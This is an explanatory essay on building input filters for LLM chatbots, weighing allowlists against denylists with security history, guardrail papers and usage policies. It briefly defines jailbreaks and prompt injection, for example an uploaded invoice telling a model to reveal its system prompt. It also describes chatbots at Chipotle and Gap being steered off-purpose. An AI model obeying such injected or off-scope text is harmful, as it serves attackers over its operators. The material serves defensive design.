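# Filtering AI inputs: permitting the intended or blocking the forbidden

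## What an input filter decides, and the two ways to write its rule

An input filter decides whether a message may reach an AI model. Companies put these filters in front of chatbots that run on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Such a model will attempt almost any request in plain language, but a bank or a museum usually wants it to handle only a few kinds. Companies can write the filter's rule in two ways. An *intended-use filter* passes only messages that fit a stated purpose, while a *forbidden-use filter* blocks only messages that match a prohibited kind. Designers of firewalls and web forms faced the same choice long before chatbots, and people who argue about AI filters borrow heavily from that experience.

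### Where the filter sits and what it can do

An input filter checks each user message and passes it to the model only if the message is approved. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of this kind that Uber runs in front of customer-facing assistants. The model can't start until the filter finishes, so a slow filter slows the whole product. Uber also checks the model's replies in a separate step.

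Text can also reach a model inside a document, such as a bill that a customer uploads or a web page that the model fetches. A filter that checks only chat messages misses that text, and Pal and colleagues do not test attacks that arrive this way.

The usual filter for website traffic, a web application firewall, either allows a request or blocks it. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026) argues that chatbots need finer controls. The paper, written by employees of the security company NeuralTrust, calls for a filter that can also mask part of a text, redirect the user to a safe reply, or alert staff while letting the message through. A filter can also hand the user to a person, so two filters that block the same message can leave the user in very different positions. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures,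 runs an AI help desk that turns away sales pitches and job applications before the model looks anything up. When a question goes beyond the desk's documentation, the system points the user to other resources or to human staff, according to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026).

### Scope, attacks and scores

Developers give a model standing instructions, known as the *system prompt*. A bank's might read: "Help customers with accounts, cards and payments, and politely decline anything else." The *scope* of an application is the set of requests its developer wants it to serve, here those about accounts, cards and payments. An *off-topic request* is any request outside the scope, whether it is harmful or harmless, and a question about cake is a harmless example. A *disguised request* is an off-topic or harmful request whose wording makes it look in scope, such as a homework problem phrased as a question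 about a loan.

A system prompt already states the assistant's scope, but a developer who cannot count on the model to keep to it has a reason to want a separate filter. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the prompt works on its own. It used system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, each with a role, a list of allowed behaviours, a list of forbidden ones and a stock reply for anything out of scope. It then put plainly off-topic exam questions to models that anyone can download. In English, Qwen-3 (235B) refused 99% of the questions, Llama-3.3 (70B) refused 70% and Llama-3.1 (8B) refused 25%. Newer models may well do better.

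Some users try to get around the instructions. A *jailbreak* is a message meant to make a model give help that it should refuse, for instance by asking it to play a character with no rules. *Prompt injection* is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's, such as a command in an uploaded invoice to reveal the system prompt. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the two by the attacker's aim, which is to get forbidden content in a jailbreak and to take over the task in an injection. Attackers often combine them. Injection is possible because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no hard barrier between them.

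Many filters rely on a *classifier*, a trained model that assigns an input to a category, usually with a score. It might give "What do I owe on my card?" a score of 0.93 for "banking". The *threshold* is the score at which the filter's decision changes. An intended-use filter with a threshold of 0.80 would pass that question, and one with a threshold of 0.95 would block it. In *JurEE not Judges*, Nasrabadi (2024) built a set of small classifiers for bank chatbots, one for each kind of risk, with scores from 0 to 1, so a bank can set a strict threshold for one risk and a lenient one for another.

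### The two rules as sets

Let Q be the set of all possible messages. An *allowlist* describes a permitted set P, and a *denylist* describes a prohibited set D. (Older texts say whitelist and blacklist, and many current ones say blocklist for denylist.) The two filters then work as follows:

- The intended-use filter passes a message if it belongs to P, and blocks everything in the complement, Q \ P.
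- The forbidden-use filter blocks a message if it belongs to D, and passes everything in the complement, Q \ D.

Suppose no message belongs to both P and D. Then both filters pass everything in P and block everything in D. They differ only on Q \ (P ∪ D), the messages on neither list. The intended-use filter blocks all of these, a policy known as *default deny*, while the forbidden-use filter passes them all, which is *default allow*.

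*Prefer whitelisting over blacklisting*, a CodePath guide for programmers, describes a system with six possible input values, A to F, whose owner wants to permit only A, B and C. An allowlist of A, B and C gives the same result as a denylist of D, E and F. But if a dangerous new value, Z, appears without the owner's knowledge, the denylist lets it in, while the allowlist blocks it.

The assumption that the permitted and prohibited sets don't overlap can fail in practice. If a bank permits "questions about card security" and prohibits "fraud", a message about a stolen card belongs to both sets. The intended-use filter then passes the message and the forbidden-use filter blocks it, the reverse of their earlier disagreement. Pal and colleagues look for such overlaps when they build their lists and assign each one to either the permitted or the prohibited side.

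The lists can cover every case with six letters but not with free text, because people can word requests in endless ways. Pal and colleagues call a full listing of either set infeasible. CodePath recommends allowlists wherever a programmer can enumerate the legitimate values, and denylists only where those values are open-ended, such as in free-form text fields. A chatbot's input is such a field, so it falls under this exception to the standard advice in favour of allowlists, unless filters that judge meaning have made the exception obsolete.

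Neither list is likely to match what the developer wants. Pal and colleagues divide Q into the messages that an assistant should process and those it should reject, and treat any filter as an approximation of that division. A *false block* is a legitimate request that the filter refuses, and a *false pass* is a message that it should have refused but let through. A gap in an allowlist produces false blocks, and a gap in a denylist produces false passes. An entry that is too broad has the opposite effect, producing false passes in an allowlist and false blocks in a denylist.

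### Six messages to a bank

This example uses a bank chatbot that serves only the bank's customers. Its allowlist covers balances and transactions, payments, cards, and the bank's products and fees. Its denylist covers violence and weapons, other crimes, hate, sexual content, and the texts of known jailbreaks. The people who wrote the lists didn't think about bereavement, so neither list mentions it. The table shows what each filter decides if it applies its list as written and recognises every entry perfectly.

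| Message | Which list covers it | Should it pass? | Intended-use filter | Forbidden-use filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is my balance?" | Allowlist | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| "How do I close my late mother's account?" | Neither | Yes | Blocks: **false block** | Passes |
| "Write me a Python script" | Neither | No | Blocks | Passes: **false pass** |
| A request for a dangerous recipe | Denylist | No | Blocks | Blocks |
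| A well-known jailbreak text | Denylist | No | Blocks | Blocks |
| A manipulative text of a new kind | Neither | No | Blocks | Passes: **false pass** |

Comparing one false block with two false passes isn't enough to tell which filter is better, because that depends on how often each kind of message arrives and how much harm each mistake does.

A filter could realistically block the question about the mother's account. Nasrabadi, who drew on chatbot data from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, counts only the class "banking related" as safe. Requests to close an account can fall under "complaint", one of five unsafe classes. A bank could send complaints to its staff instead of refusing them, but a filter that blocks every unsafe class would reject the bereaved customer's question.

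The Python script resembles a case involving the restaurant chain Chipotle's support chatbot, which takes food orders. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, developers found in 2026 that the chatbot would also write Python code, and one of them connected it to a programming tool as a free coding assistant. The lawyer Joseph DeMarco told Gizmodo that this was "off-topic from what the company wants it to be used for" but involved no hacking. Other cases cause companies more embarrassment than expense. The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* describes how a user got the clothing retailer Gap's chatbot to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany, after which the software's supplier apologised to Gap.

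A denylist of attacks catches few requests like these. When Pal and colleagues tested one on its own with four kinds of assistant, including a banking one, it caught 87.2% of the adversarial messages but only 14.5% of the off-topic ones. A developer can add off-topic subjects to a denylist, but can't list every subject unrelated to banking. Some developers would not mind letting these requests through. Uber's system lets the owner of each assistant choose whether to refuse harmless off-topic requests, and if the owner is content to answer them, the script is no longer a false pass.

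### The list, the default and the recogniser

People discussing allowlists and denylists often conflate three choices: which set of messages the rule describes, what the filter does with a message that no rule covers, and how it recognises that a message belongs to a set.

A list of permitted or blocked elements does not by itself determine what happens to an element that is missing from it. The glossary of security terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *allowlist* as a documented list of the specific elements that a policy permits, and a blocklist as the same kind of list for elements that a policy blocks. Neither definition covers unlisted elements, and the allowlist entry includes a case where they need not be refused. For accounts that let people log in to many websites, the allowlist commonly names the sites that may connect without asking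 the user, while sites that are not on the list can still ask.

AI systems can also combine the two approaches, using a filter that allows by default in front of a system that handles a narrow list of tasks. Ryt Bank, a licensed Malaysian bank, uses a chatbot as its main interface, and *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) prints the chatbot's instructions. A forbidden-use filter first checks each message against eight prohibited categories and marks everything else as safe. An intent classifier then sorts the remaining messages into five kinds of banking request and one class for casual or off-topic talk. The part of the system that answers general questions is instructed to politely decline queries outside banking and steer the customer back. Our Python request matches none of the prohibited categories as printed, so it would probably pass the filter and then be politely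 redirected.

Recognition can work by exact match, by pattern or by learned judgement. Schulhoff's 2024 beginner's tutorial, *Filtering*, describes the simplest version, in which a few lines of code look for listed words. A denylist rejects any message that contains one of them, and an allowlist accepts only listed words. This fails quickly with real customers. A filter looking for the word "transfer" would miss "tsfr 200 to bank acc", a sample message from Chua and colleagues, but match a question about a football transfer. Ryt Bank therefore trained its intent classifier on roughly 100,000 examples, including typos and mixed languages. As a stopgap when someone reports a new jailbreak pattern, the bank's staff can still add a phrase to the filter's instructions within hours and retrain the model later.

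Pal and colleagues compared four recognisers for Uber: a measure of how closely a message resembles stored examples, a language model given a written description of both lists, a combination of these two, and a classifier trained on examples from each assistant. They chose the language model alone, partly because it can be used for a new assistant without new training.

The table applies differently when a filter uses a learned classifier. With exact matching, the default decides every message that isn't on the list, whereas a classifier can sort any message by what it resembles. The forbidden-use filter might therefore block the new manipulative text because it is similar to older attacks, and the intended-use filter might pass the same text as a banking question because it mentions an account number. The intended-use filter might also pass the bereaved customer's question, if its category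 for "accounts" is broad enough to include a dead parent's. How well an AI filter works therefore depends on the quality of its classifier as well as on its default, and evidence from older filters, many of which match exactly, applies only in part.

Supporters of the two rules disagree on three points. The first is how well each filter handles new attacks. Default deny has an obvious advantage in theory, but disguised requests may remove much of it. The second is how much work it takes to keep the rules current. An allowlist needs an edit whenever the bank launches a product or customers start asking something new, and a denylist needs one whenever attackers find a new trick. The third is how much false blocks harm the people who receive them, and whether a bank can let through the customer whose mother has died without letting everyone else through.

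## The case for permitting only the intended use

The case for intended-use filters assumes that whoever writes the rules will make mistakes. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. Under one of them, *fail-safe defaults*, designers start by giving no one access and then specify who may have it. Smith (2012) reviewed the eight principles and found that this one still thrived, often under the name "deny by default".

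### Which mistakes come to light

Saltzer and Schroeder defended the principle by comparing two mistakes. Suppose an administrator forgets someone when writing the access rules for a payroll file. If the rules list the people who may read it, that person can't open the file and complains. If the rules list the people who may *not* read it, that person can read everyone's salary and has no reason to mention it. In the passage reprinted in Massacci's *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, they call the mistaken refusal "a safe situation, since it will be quickly detected", while the mistaken permission "may go unnoticed in normal use". They also expected the designers of any large system to overlook some things, and wanted those things to stay inaccessible.

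Suppose a bank's chatbot has an intended-use filter, and its developers forget to include lost cards in the list of permitted topics. The filter turns away customers who have lost a card, some of them phone the bank, and the developers add the missing entry. If a forbidden-use filter's list omits some kind of fraud, the chatbot answers the fraudster, who has no reason to tell the bank about the gap.

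Developers can also look for mistakes in the filter's records, where false blocks are easier to find. If a chatbot receives 10,000 messages a day and the filter blocks 500, developers can find every false block by checking those 500, but they have to search the other 9,500 for false passes. This favours intended-use filters only because gaps in their lists produce false blocks. A disguised request that gets past an intended-use filter is as hard to find as one that gets past a forbidden-use filter.

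The argument also relies on people complaining when they are wrongly blocked. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about shared computers whose users had accounts, and an employee who needs a file for work will ask for it. A customer turned away by a bank's chatbot may give up, or assume that the refusal is the bank's policy. A bank that wants to find its false blocks has to give customers an easy way to object, or pay someone to read the blocked messages.

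Massacci questions whether a refusal is safe. Saltzer and Schroeder tacitly assumed that people use a computer to get information. Someone who is refused more information still has whatever they had before, so the refusal does no damage. That stops being true once software controls physical things. Massacci's main example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019. In Massacci's account, the pilots tried to take control back from the plane's anti-stall software, which was acting on faulty sensor data, and the software overrode them. A customer reporting a stolen card faces a milder version of the same problem, because the thief can keep spending while the chatbot refuses to discuss it. Smith's own illustration of fail-safe defaults, a shop's back door, allows for such cases because the door stays locked against thieves but has a panic lock that opens in an emergency.

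### Ranum's attack on listing what is bad

Marcus Ranum, who helped invent the firewall, put the case bluntly in his 2005 essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*. He ranked "default permit", his name for default allow, as the dumbest, followed by "enumerating badness", the habit of keeping a list of everything harmful.

Ranum traced both to the early days of internet connections, when network managers switched off a few risky services, such as remote login, and let everything else through. Whenever someone found a weakness in another service, the managers had to decide whether to block that one too, preferably before an attacker used it. Listing the dangers seemed reasonable when there were only about 15 well-known ways to break into a network. By 2005 a typical antivirus program recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and industry analysts counted between 200 and 700 new threats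 a month. Ranum had about 30 programs on his own computer. He thought it foolish to track 75,000 bad things when "even a simpleton could track 30 pieces of Goodness", and he wanted a computer that would run only those 30.

One of Ranum's examples concerns inputs, so it is closer to the case of a chatbot. An online bank wanted the device that distributed its web traffic to divert known attacks, but Ranum persuaded it to do the opposite. The device held a complete list of the site's correctly formed web addresses and sent every request that didn't match to a separate, locked-down server. He reported that the site had "withstood the test of time quite well", though this is a consultant's account of a single site. The bank could make a complete list because it had created every address, but it doesn't write the messages its customers would send to a chatbot.

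Gary McGraw, a software security specialist, backed Ranum in a magazine column that November. He argued that a denylist can never be finished because "the list of all possible dangerous things is infinite", and pointed out that employers already apply default deny to people. Bank tellers may carry out only a small set of transactions. A receptionist's duties include answering the phone and sorting the mail, and employers don't write down that receptionists mustn't sign merger papers. The teller is a better model for a chatbot than Ranum's 30 programs because a teller's permissions are tasks, so customers can ask for their balance in any words they like and the teller works out what they want.

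But Ranum compared all the viruses that an antivirus company had found anywhere with the programs on just one man's computer. *The dark side of whitelisting* (Bontchev, 2007) made the comparison worldwide and got the opposite result. Bontchev, an antivirus researcher, reported that the company Bit9 had already put 2.7 billion files on its global list of legitimate software and was aiming for 10 billion. Microsoft alone was producing about 500,000 new executable files a day, while antivirus companies had to deal with some 5,000 new malicious programs a month.

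Still, the owner of a single computer faces roughly the lopsided comparison that Ranum describes. The owner needs only their own programs to run, but a virus could arrive from anywhere. Bontchev accepts that the software on one machine stays more or less constant, but he objects that most owners can't tell whether a new program is safe to add, and that if they could, they wouldn't need the protection. He would therefore confine the approach to tightly controlled workplaces with a competent administrator, a short list of permitted programs and a ban on installing anything new. A bank's chatbot looks much like such a workplace, since it has a professional owner and a narrow purpose.

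### Is the advice practical?

Daniel Miessler, a security writer, objected soon after the essay came out that hardly anyone could follow its advice, because most administrators look after systems that other people built and barely have the power to get a patch installed, let alone change how the whole system handles security. He thought that allowing only what is good was a great idea in principle, and he was happy for designers to build it into future products.

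Ranum had already answered a version of this complaint from executives, who often told him that their networks were too complicated for anyone to know every program in use. He replied that a chief technology officer who had no idea what the company's technology was doing couldn't plan for growth or disasters either. His reply may embarrass an executive, but it doesn't help Miessler's administrator, who has no authority to change anything.

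Critics also raised the problem of scale. In a 2005 mailing-list discussion, *Hacking's American as Apple Cider*, one of them imagined a company with 1,000 users and 1,000 programs, which would require a million decisions about who may run what. Nick Drage replied that most staff need at most 20 programs. Ranum replied that many organisations give everyone the same set of programs, which cuts the million decisions to at most 1,000, one per program. He admitted that many users hate this, but showed little sympathy for them.

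Default deny did take more work, though, and Ranum seems to have become readier to admit it. In 2005 he wrote that it was "not that much harder" than the alternative. In 2011 he debated the question with the security expert Bruce Schneier. According to Tubin (2013), who worked for the security company Trusteer, Ranum argued that denylists had failed to keep up with the rapid growth of malware and that companies should accept the burden of managing an allowlist. Ranum also brought up passport control, an example Schneier credits to him in *Whitelisting vs. Blacklisting*. Border officers wave some travellers through, arrest others on sight and question the people in between, so even Ranum's example uses both kinds of list.

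Miessler's objection has less force against AI filters, because a company that launches a chatbot is designing something new and has usually written down its scope in the system prompt. Dinis Cruz, a security consultant who agreed with Ranum about default deny, raised a doubt that is harder to dismiss. He asked how owners can allow only valid activity when they don't know what valid activity looks like. McGraw similarly says that default deny works if the owner has "a solid handle" on what people need to do. Rich Kulawiec, a network engineer, thinks a good way to learn this is to start with a rule that denies everything, because it forces the administrator to find out which traffic is necessary. A bank can similarly learn what its customers need by reading real conversations before it switches the filter on, but it will still miss rare requests, such as how to close a dead parent's account.

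### From programs to sentences

Researchers who build AI filters have adopted much of this argument. In *LLMZ+* (2025), Pawelek, Patel and colleagues compared filters that look for malicious prompts to antivirus software, because both rely on definitions that someone has to update whenever a new attack appears. If the updates come late, the filter "fails silently", meaning that new attacks get through while its owners keep trusting it. *LLMZ+* proposes copying firewall administrators, who permit a few kinds of traffic and deny the rest. Its filter checks whether a message fits the business that the chatbot serves, so it doesn't need a list of attacks. The allowlist can also go out of date, but its owners are more likely to notice, because the customers it wrongly turns away may complain.

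This reasoning takes for granted that a narrow application has few legitimate requests while attackers have endless wordings. The comparison is unfair, because it counts requests by meaning and attacks by wording. Suppose a bank permits n tasks, and let W(t) be the set of all messages that ask for task t. The permitted set is then

P = W(t₁) ∪ W(t₂) ∪ … ∪ W(tₙ).

McGraw's point about dangerous things applies equally to ordinary questions about a bank balance, because each W(t) is enormous even if n is small. If such a question has ten places where the customer can choose among three expressions, that one pattern yields 3¹⁰ = 59,049 wordings, not counting typos.

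Counting both sides by meaning is fairer, but then the allowlist's advantage nearly disappears. Ryt Bank's lists of eight prohibited categories and five kinds of banking request are about equally long. A developer could even shorten them to one entry each, "anything harmful" and "anything about banking". When a filter judges meaning, the length of its list depends mostly on how someone drafted it, so there is no real equivalent of Ranum's 75,000 against 30.

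A better argument for the allowlist is that the bank knows more about its own business than about its attackers. It can ask its staff and customers what its chatbot is for, but it has no similar way to learn what attackers will try next year. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Does it Matter if It's Black or White(listing)?*, Henry Harrison of the security company Detica said that antivirus software "cannot detect things that are bad, but not known". That claim is too strong for a filter that judges meaning, which may catch a familiar trick in new words, but it applies better to entirely new kinds of tricks.

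A message can be legitimate and hostile at once, which weakens the claim that an intended-use filter can ignore attacks altogether. Bontchev described the same problem with programs. An allowlist that approves Microsoft Word doesn't stop harmful code hidden in a document that Word opens. Similarly, a message can ask for a bank balance and also carry a prompt injection, and a filter that checks only whether the message concerns banking may pass it. Pawelek and colleagues' filter considers more than purpose, since its instructions tie its risk scores to signs of a prompt attack.

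### Where supporters would not use it

Pawelek and colleagues focus on chatbots for jobs such as customer support, payments and help with choosing a product. They say they are not trying to protect public, all-purpose assistants, where the user chooses the topic of each conversation.

Leaving out all-purpose assistants is logical because they are meant to help with anything that isn't prohibited, so their permitted set P is Q \ D. Every message is then either permitted or forbidden, and an intended-use filter would make the same decisions as a forbidden-use filter. Pawelek and colleagues also argue that attackers have less to gain from all-purpose assistants, which generally lack access to confidential data. This argument is less convincing for an assistant that a user has connected to their email.

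Many workplace assistants have a broader purpose than a bank's chatbot but a narrower one than an all-purpose assistant. If a company's assistant drafts letters, summarises documents and writes code, its stated purpose is hardly more specific than "work", and almost any harmless request could be part of somebody's job.

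## The case for blocking only the forbidden use

Supporters of forbidden-use filters start from cases like an assistant that can help with almost any job, where it is much easier to describe the forbidden uses than the intended ones. Their reasoning is older than AI, and Bruce Schneier set out much of it in 2011, in his half of the exchange with Ranum.

### Offices and casinos

Schneier looked at where each kind of list already works. An office expects only a handful of people, so its door has an allowlist, and only those with the key or the combination can open it. A casino wants almost everybody to come in and gamble, so it has a denylist and bars only the few people named in its black book.

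Schneier thought offices use locks mainly because locks work without staff, though it is also easier to list the people who may enter than everyone who may not. A casino, by contrast, has to pay people to spot banned gamblers. Computers remove this drawback because software can check a denylist "largely for free". He added that confining most owners to a fixed set of programs makes little sense because computers are so complicated and programs so varied. His exceptions were the computers in hotel lobbies and airline lounges, which often offer only a browser and a few business programs. A bank's chatbot has a similarly narrow purpose, so his argument applies better to an all-purpose assistant, which is more like a home computer.

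Scott Charney of Microsoft proposed that only computers with a health certificate should be able to reach the internet. Jennifer Gilburg, a marketing director at Intel, told Infosecurity Magazine that she expected online shops to hate the idea, because a trader "would rather take the occasional fraudulent transaction" than risk turning away a good one. If a shop makes £20 on a good sale and loses £100 on a fraudulent one, it gains by accepting unknown customers as long as good sales outnumber frauds by more than five to one.

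Gilburg's trader loses money to fraud, so the trader has a reason to get the balance right. A chatbot's owner may not have that reason, because if the chatbot helps someone cheat a stranger, the stranger is harmed and the owner still keeps the legitimate customers.

### Uses that nobody planned

An allowlist would reduce an all-purpose assistant's sales and also block uses its developers had not foreseen. In *The Generative Pattern*, Zittrain (2008) used *generativity* to mean a system's capacity to produce "unanticipated change" when anyone can contribute to it without a filter. The designers of Internet Protocol, the basic scheme for moving data across the internet, made few assumptions about what people would use it for, and other people then built email, the web and video streaming on top of it. A list of approved uses drawn up at the start could hardly have included the web, because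 nobody had invented it yet.

This weakens Saltzer and Schroeder's point that mistaken refusals are soon noticed. An employee who can't open a payroll file will complain, but people won't complain about missing a new use for a tool if they never got the chance to discover it.

Unpredictable uses can also be a reason for caution. When OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 models in 2020, it admitted that it couldn't anticipate all the consequences, so it limited access to approved customers and uses. Its staff reviewed each application before launch, asking how open-ended it was and who would use it. OpenAI thought it "inherently safer" to widen access over time.

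OpenAI widened access to its models in stages. When it dropped its waiting list, it argued that more developers would "find creative ways" to apply the models, though it still reviewed their applications. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) shows that in October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and that in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications, planning to monitor for violations instead. One of the largest AI developers had gone from something close to an allowlist to a denylist in little more than two years. The changelog gives no reason for the change, and the labour of reviewing every application may have mattered as much as the hope of creative uses.

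Zittrain acknowledges that a single-purpose appliance can be safer than an open-ended tool, because its designers can often anticipate how people will abuse it. He also warns that people who have run harmful code by mistake can come to distrust all new code and ask for more restricted machines. Default allow is therefore likely to last only if something else stops the worst abuses.

### Can developers name the worst harms?

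Supporters of forbidden-use filters answer that the gravest harms fall into a few classes that a developer can list. Askell and Carlsmith take a similar view of the model's own decisions in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They want Claude to rely mostly on judgement, but they set a few "hard constraints" that no instruction can lift, including refusals to help create biological weapons or child sexual abuse material. Anthropic says it reserves such rules for "especially high-stakes behaviors" because fixed rules can fail in situations nobody anticipated.

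The usage policies of large AI developers, which customers must accept, are mostly lists of prohibitions. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers the chatbot Grok, is the plainest about allowing use by default. It introduces its rules with "You are free to use our Service so long as", followed by conditions such as obeying the law and not harming people. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has fifteen headings that start with "Do Not", and OpenAI lists what customers "cannot use our services for", including weapons development, real-money gambling and academic dishonesty. None of the three companies requires an ordinary request to fit a stated purpose.

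Purpose does matter in a few cases. OpenAI forbids national security, law enforcement and intelligence work unless it has reviewed and approved the use, so these uses are denied by default under a policy that otherwise allows by default. Anthropic permits people to test a computer system for weaknesses if the system's owner has authorised it. It also permits some sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis and credit decisions, if a qualified person reviews the recommendation and the person affected knows that AI was involved. A filter that receives only the text of a message can't check any of these conditions.

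Developers disagree about which uses to forbid. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and found that they shared most of their prohibitions. But Stability AI's policy had more than 45 entries, while the Technology Innovation Institute's policy for Falcon 180B banned little beyond harming minors, disinformation and harassment. Only six of the 30 explicitly prohibited content related to weapons, which most people would count among the gravest harms. Many policies also had catch-all clauses, such as a ban on anything illegal, to cover what the drafters had left out.

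An entry can also be too broad. The technology news site Neowin reported that Anthropic had replaced a blanket ban on political content with narrower bans on deceptive or disruptive uses. A filter that strictly enforced the old ban would have blocked a lot of harmless political writing.

These documents are weak evidence about filters, because they set rules for customers and a company may enforce them in other ways, such as by closing accounts. Klyman reports that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies. The policies do show which default the companies chose when describing acceptable use of an all-purpose product. Microsoft chose the opposite default for a much narrower product, its face recognition service, which is available only for certain uses, and customers must select theirs when they register.

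### The reply to "enumerating badness"

Ranum's complaint about keeping lists of everything harmful applies to filters that need a separate entry for each threat. Modern supporters of denylists reply that a trained classifier can flag wording it never saw in training, so a single category such as fraud replaces thousands of entries.

Antivirus specialists made a similar reply before language models existed. Kurt Wismer, commenting on Schneier's essay, objected that antivirus software had never been only a denylist and that the first antivirus program wasn't a scanner.

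A classifier helps an allowlist just as much, so both filters can still misjudge new *kinds* of message. An intended-use filter tends to block new kinds of legitimate request, and a forbidden-use filter tends to let through new kinds of harm.

For an all-purpose assistant, this comparison seems to favour the denylist. People keep finding new uses for the assistant, whereas attackers usually use new tricks to cause familiar harms, such as stealing money or making a weapon. A filter that detects the harm can block the request even if the trick is new. That advantage disappears if the trick disguises the harm well enough that the classifier misses it.

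Catch-all clauses such as "anything illegal" are also hard to build into a classifier. A lawyer can apply such a clause to a case nobody foresaw, but a developer needs examples to make a classifier do the same, and there are no examples of a harm nobody has thought of.

### Who decides what the tool is for

Schneier also objected to allowlists because whoever keeps the list controls what everyone else can do. The iPhone ran only programs Apple had approved, and Nintendo's Wii worked similarly. He thought the manufacturers did this mainly to control the market and presented it partly as a security measure. In his view, "more security equals less liberty" in such cases.

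He conceded that many customers didn't seem to mind. Apple's control hadn't hurt iPhone sales, and he would have liked an allowlist for the computers of his less technical relatives. Some of his readers thought he had conceded too much. One pointed out that people may use Facebook because their friends do, whatever they think of its rules. Another had bought an Android phone because it could install programs from anywhere, and although he still got all of his from Google's store, he thought the freedom to leave kept Google honest.

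Someone other than the manufacturer can keep an allowlist. Schneier expected that people who wanted control of their computers might maintain a personal allowlist, though he thought a denylist more likely. An assistant's user could likewise set its scope, for example by telling it to discuss only homework.

Companies can also use denylists to protect their business. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models to train substitutes for them, and SpaceXSI forbids using its service to develop competing products. But a company with a denylist has to state such a ban, so customers can read it and object, whereas one with an allowlist can shut out a rival by never approving it.

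### One model, many narrow applications

Supporters of intended-use filters have a good answer to much of this. A filter usually protects an application, not the model behind it. The model behind a bank's chatbot may have thousands of uses, but the bank wants only a few of them. Zittrain describes a similar arrangement in the TiVo, a television recorder built on Linux, a general-purpose operating system that anyone may adapt. The TiVo runs almost nothing except the code its makers choose, but that restriction doesn't stop anyone else from putting Linux to a new use.

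AI developers accept this division of labour. In 2020 OpenAI listed topic limits among the constraints that could make an application safer. Askell and Carlsmith let *operators*, the companies that build products on Claude, stop it from producing anything unrelated to their "core use case".

An operator who wants default deny has to ask for it. If the system prompt neither covers nor excludes a request, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to help in most cases, guided by what the operator would probably want. For example, they write that a customer service assistant for a piece of software can typically answer a general coding question, because the operator would probably be happy for it to do so, though a restaurant that pays for the answers might not be.

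Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. An input filter can unintentionally remove both protections, because Claude never sees blocked messages. A developer who adds an intended-use filter therefore has to build the same protections into the filter's reply.

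### Letting the traffic decide

Schneier thought the right list depends on how many people the owner wants to admit, because computer networks sometimes resemble the office and sometimes the shop that wants everyone as a customer. Infosecurity Magazine turned this into a rule to use an allowlist if bad cases outnumber good ones, and a denylist if the reverse is true.

The rule leaves out how much each mistake costs, which was Gilburg's point. Both considerations fit into one comparison. Take the messages on neither list, since these are the ones that the two defaults treat differently. Let *r* be the share of them that are legitimate, *B* the average cost of a false block and *A* the average cost of a false pass. Default deny then costs *rB* per unlisted message and default allow costs (1 − *r*)*A*, so default deny is the cheaper policy when

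(1 − *r*)*A* > *rB*.

Suppose a bank's chatbot receives 400 messages a day that are on neither list, of which 80 are legitimate and 320 are off-topic. Bad cases outnumber good ones by four to one, so the magazine's rule favours an allowlist. But if each wrongly blocked customer phones the bank, at a cost of £5 a call, default deny costs £400 a day. If the chatbot can answer an off-topic question for a penny, default allow costs £3.20 a day. Default deny becomes cheaper if the off-topic questions also lead to one embarrassing conversation a week that costs the bank £7,000, because that adds £1,000 a day to the cost of default allow.

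Askell and Carlsmith reason in much the same way about Claude's own answers. They suggest imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message and treating the reply as a policy for all of them. Most people who ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably answer. Some tasks are so dangerous that it should refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse the help. Others are acceptable even if most people asking mean harm, because they could do little damage or because the benefit to everyone else is large. They also hold that any refusal may have a downside, and write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially" safe.

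Refusing a million people to stop one makes sense only if the misuse would do about a million times as much harm as a single mistaken refusal. Few harms are that large, and developers already prohibit the obvious ones by name. With those on the denylist, the remaining mistakes may do little enough harm to justify allowing everything else by default in an all-purpose assistant. The weak point is the estimate of that harm, because one catastrophic kind of request that nobody thought to list could outweigh all the others, and nobody can know in advance how much harm it would do.

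## How filters that recognise intended use are built and tested

A bank that chooses default deny for its chatbot needs software that recognises whether a message fits the chatbot's purpose, however the customer words it. Developers have tried methods ranging from a single similarity score to a mathematical limit on the chatbot's replies. Several report error rates close to zero, but mostly on off-topic messages that were easy to spot.

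### Comparing texts by similarity

The simplest method needs no written list of topics. An *embedding model* turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software can then compare two texts by the cosine of the angle between their lists, *a* and *b*:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The result is close to 1 for texts about the same thing and usually much lower for unrelated ones.

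*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant for railway engineers that checks each question against its own documents. It retrieves passages, measures how similar each one is to the question, and rejects the question if the average similarity is below 0.3. Three passages with similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 average 0.33, so that question would pass. A second check compares the finished reply with the same passages and requires an average similarity of at least 0.5. The documents act as the allowlist, so nobody has to write one, but the assistant may reject a good railway question if the relevant document is missing.

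A message's similarity to a chatbot's system prompt is a crude guide to the message's purpose. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, tested a filter that made this comparison. Of the messages it blocked, 97% were off-topic, but it blocked only 42% of all off-topic messages. Requiring greater similarity would block more off-topic messages, but also more legitimate ones.

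### A second model as gatekeeper

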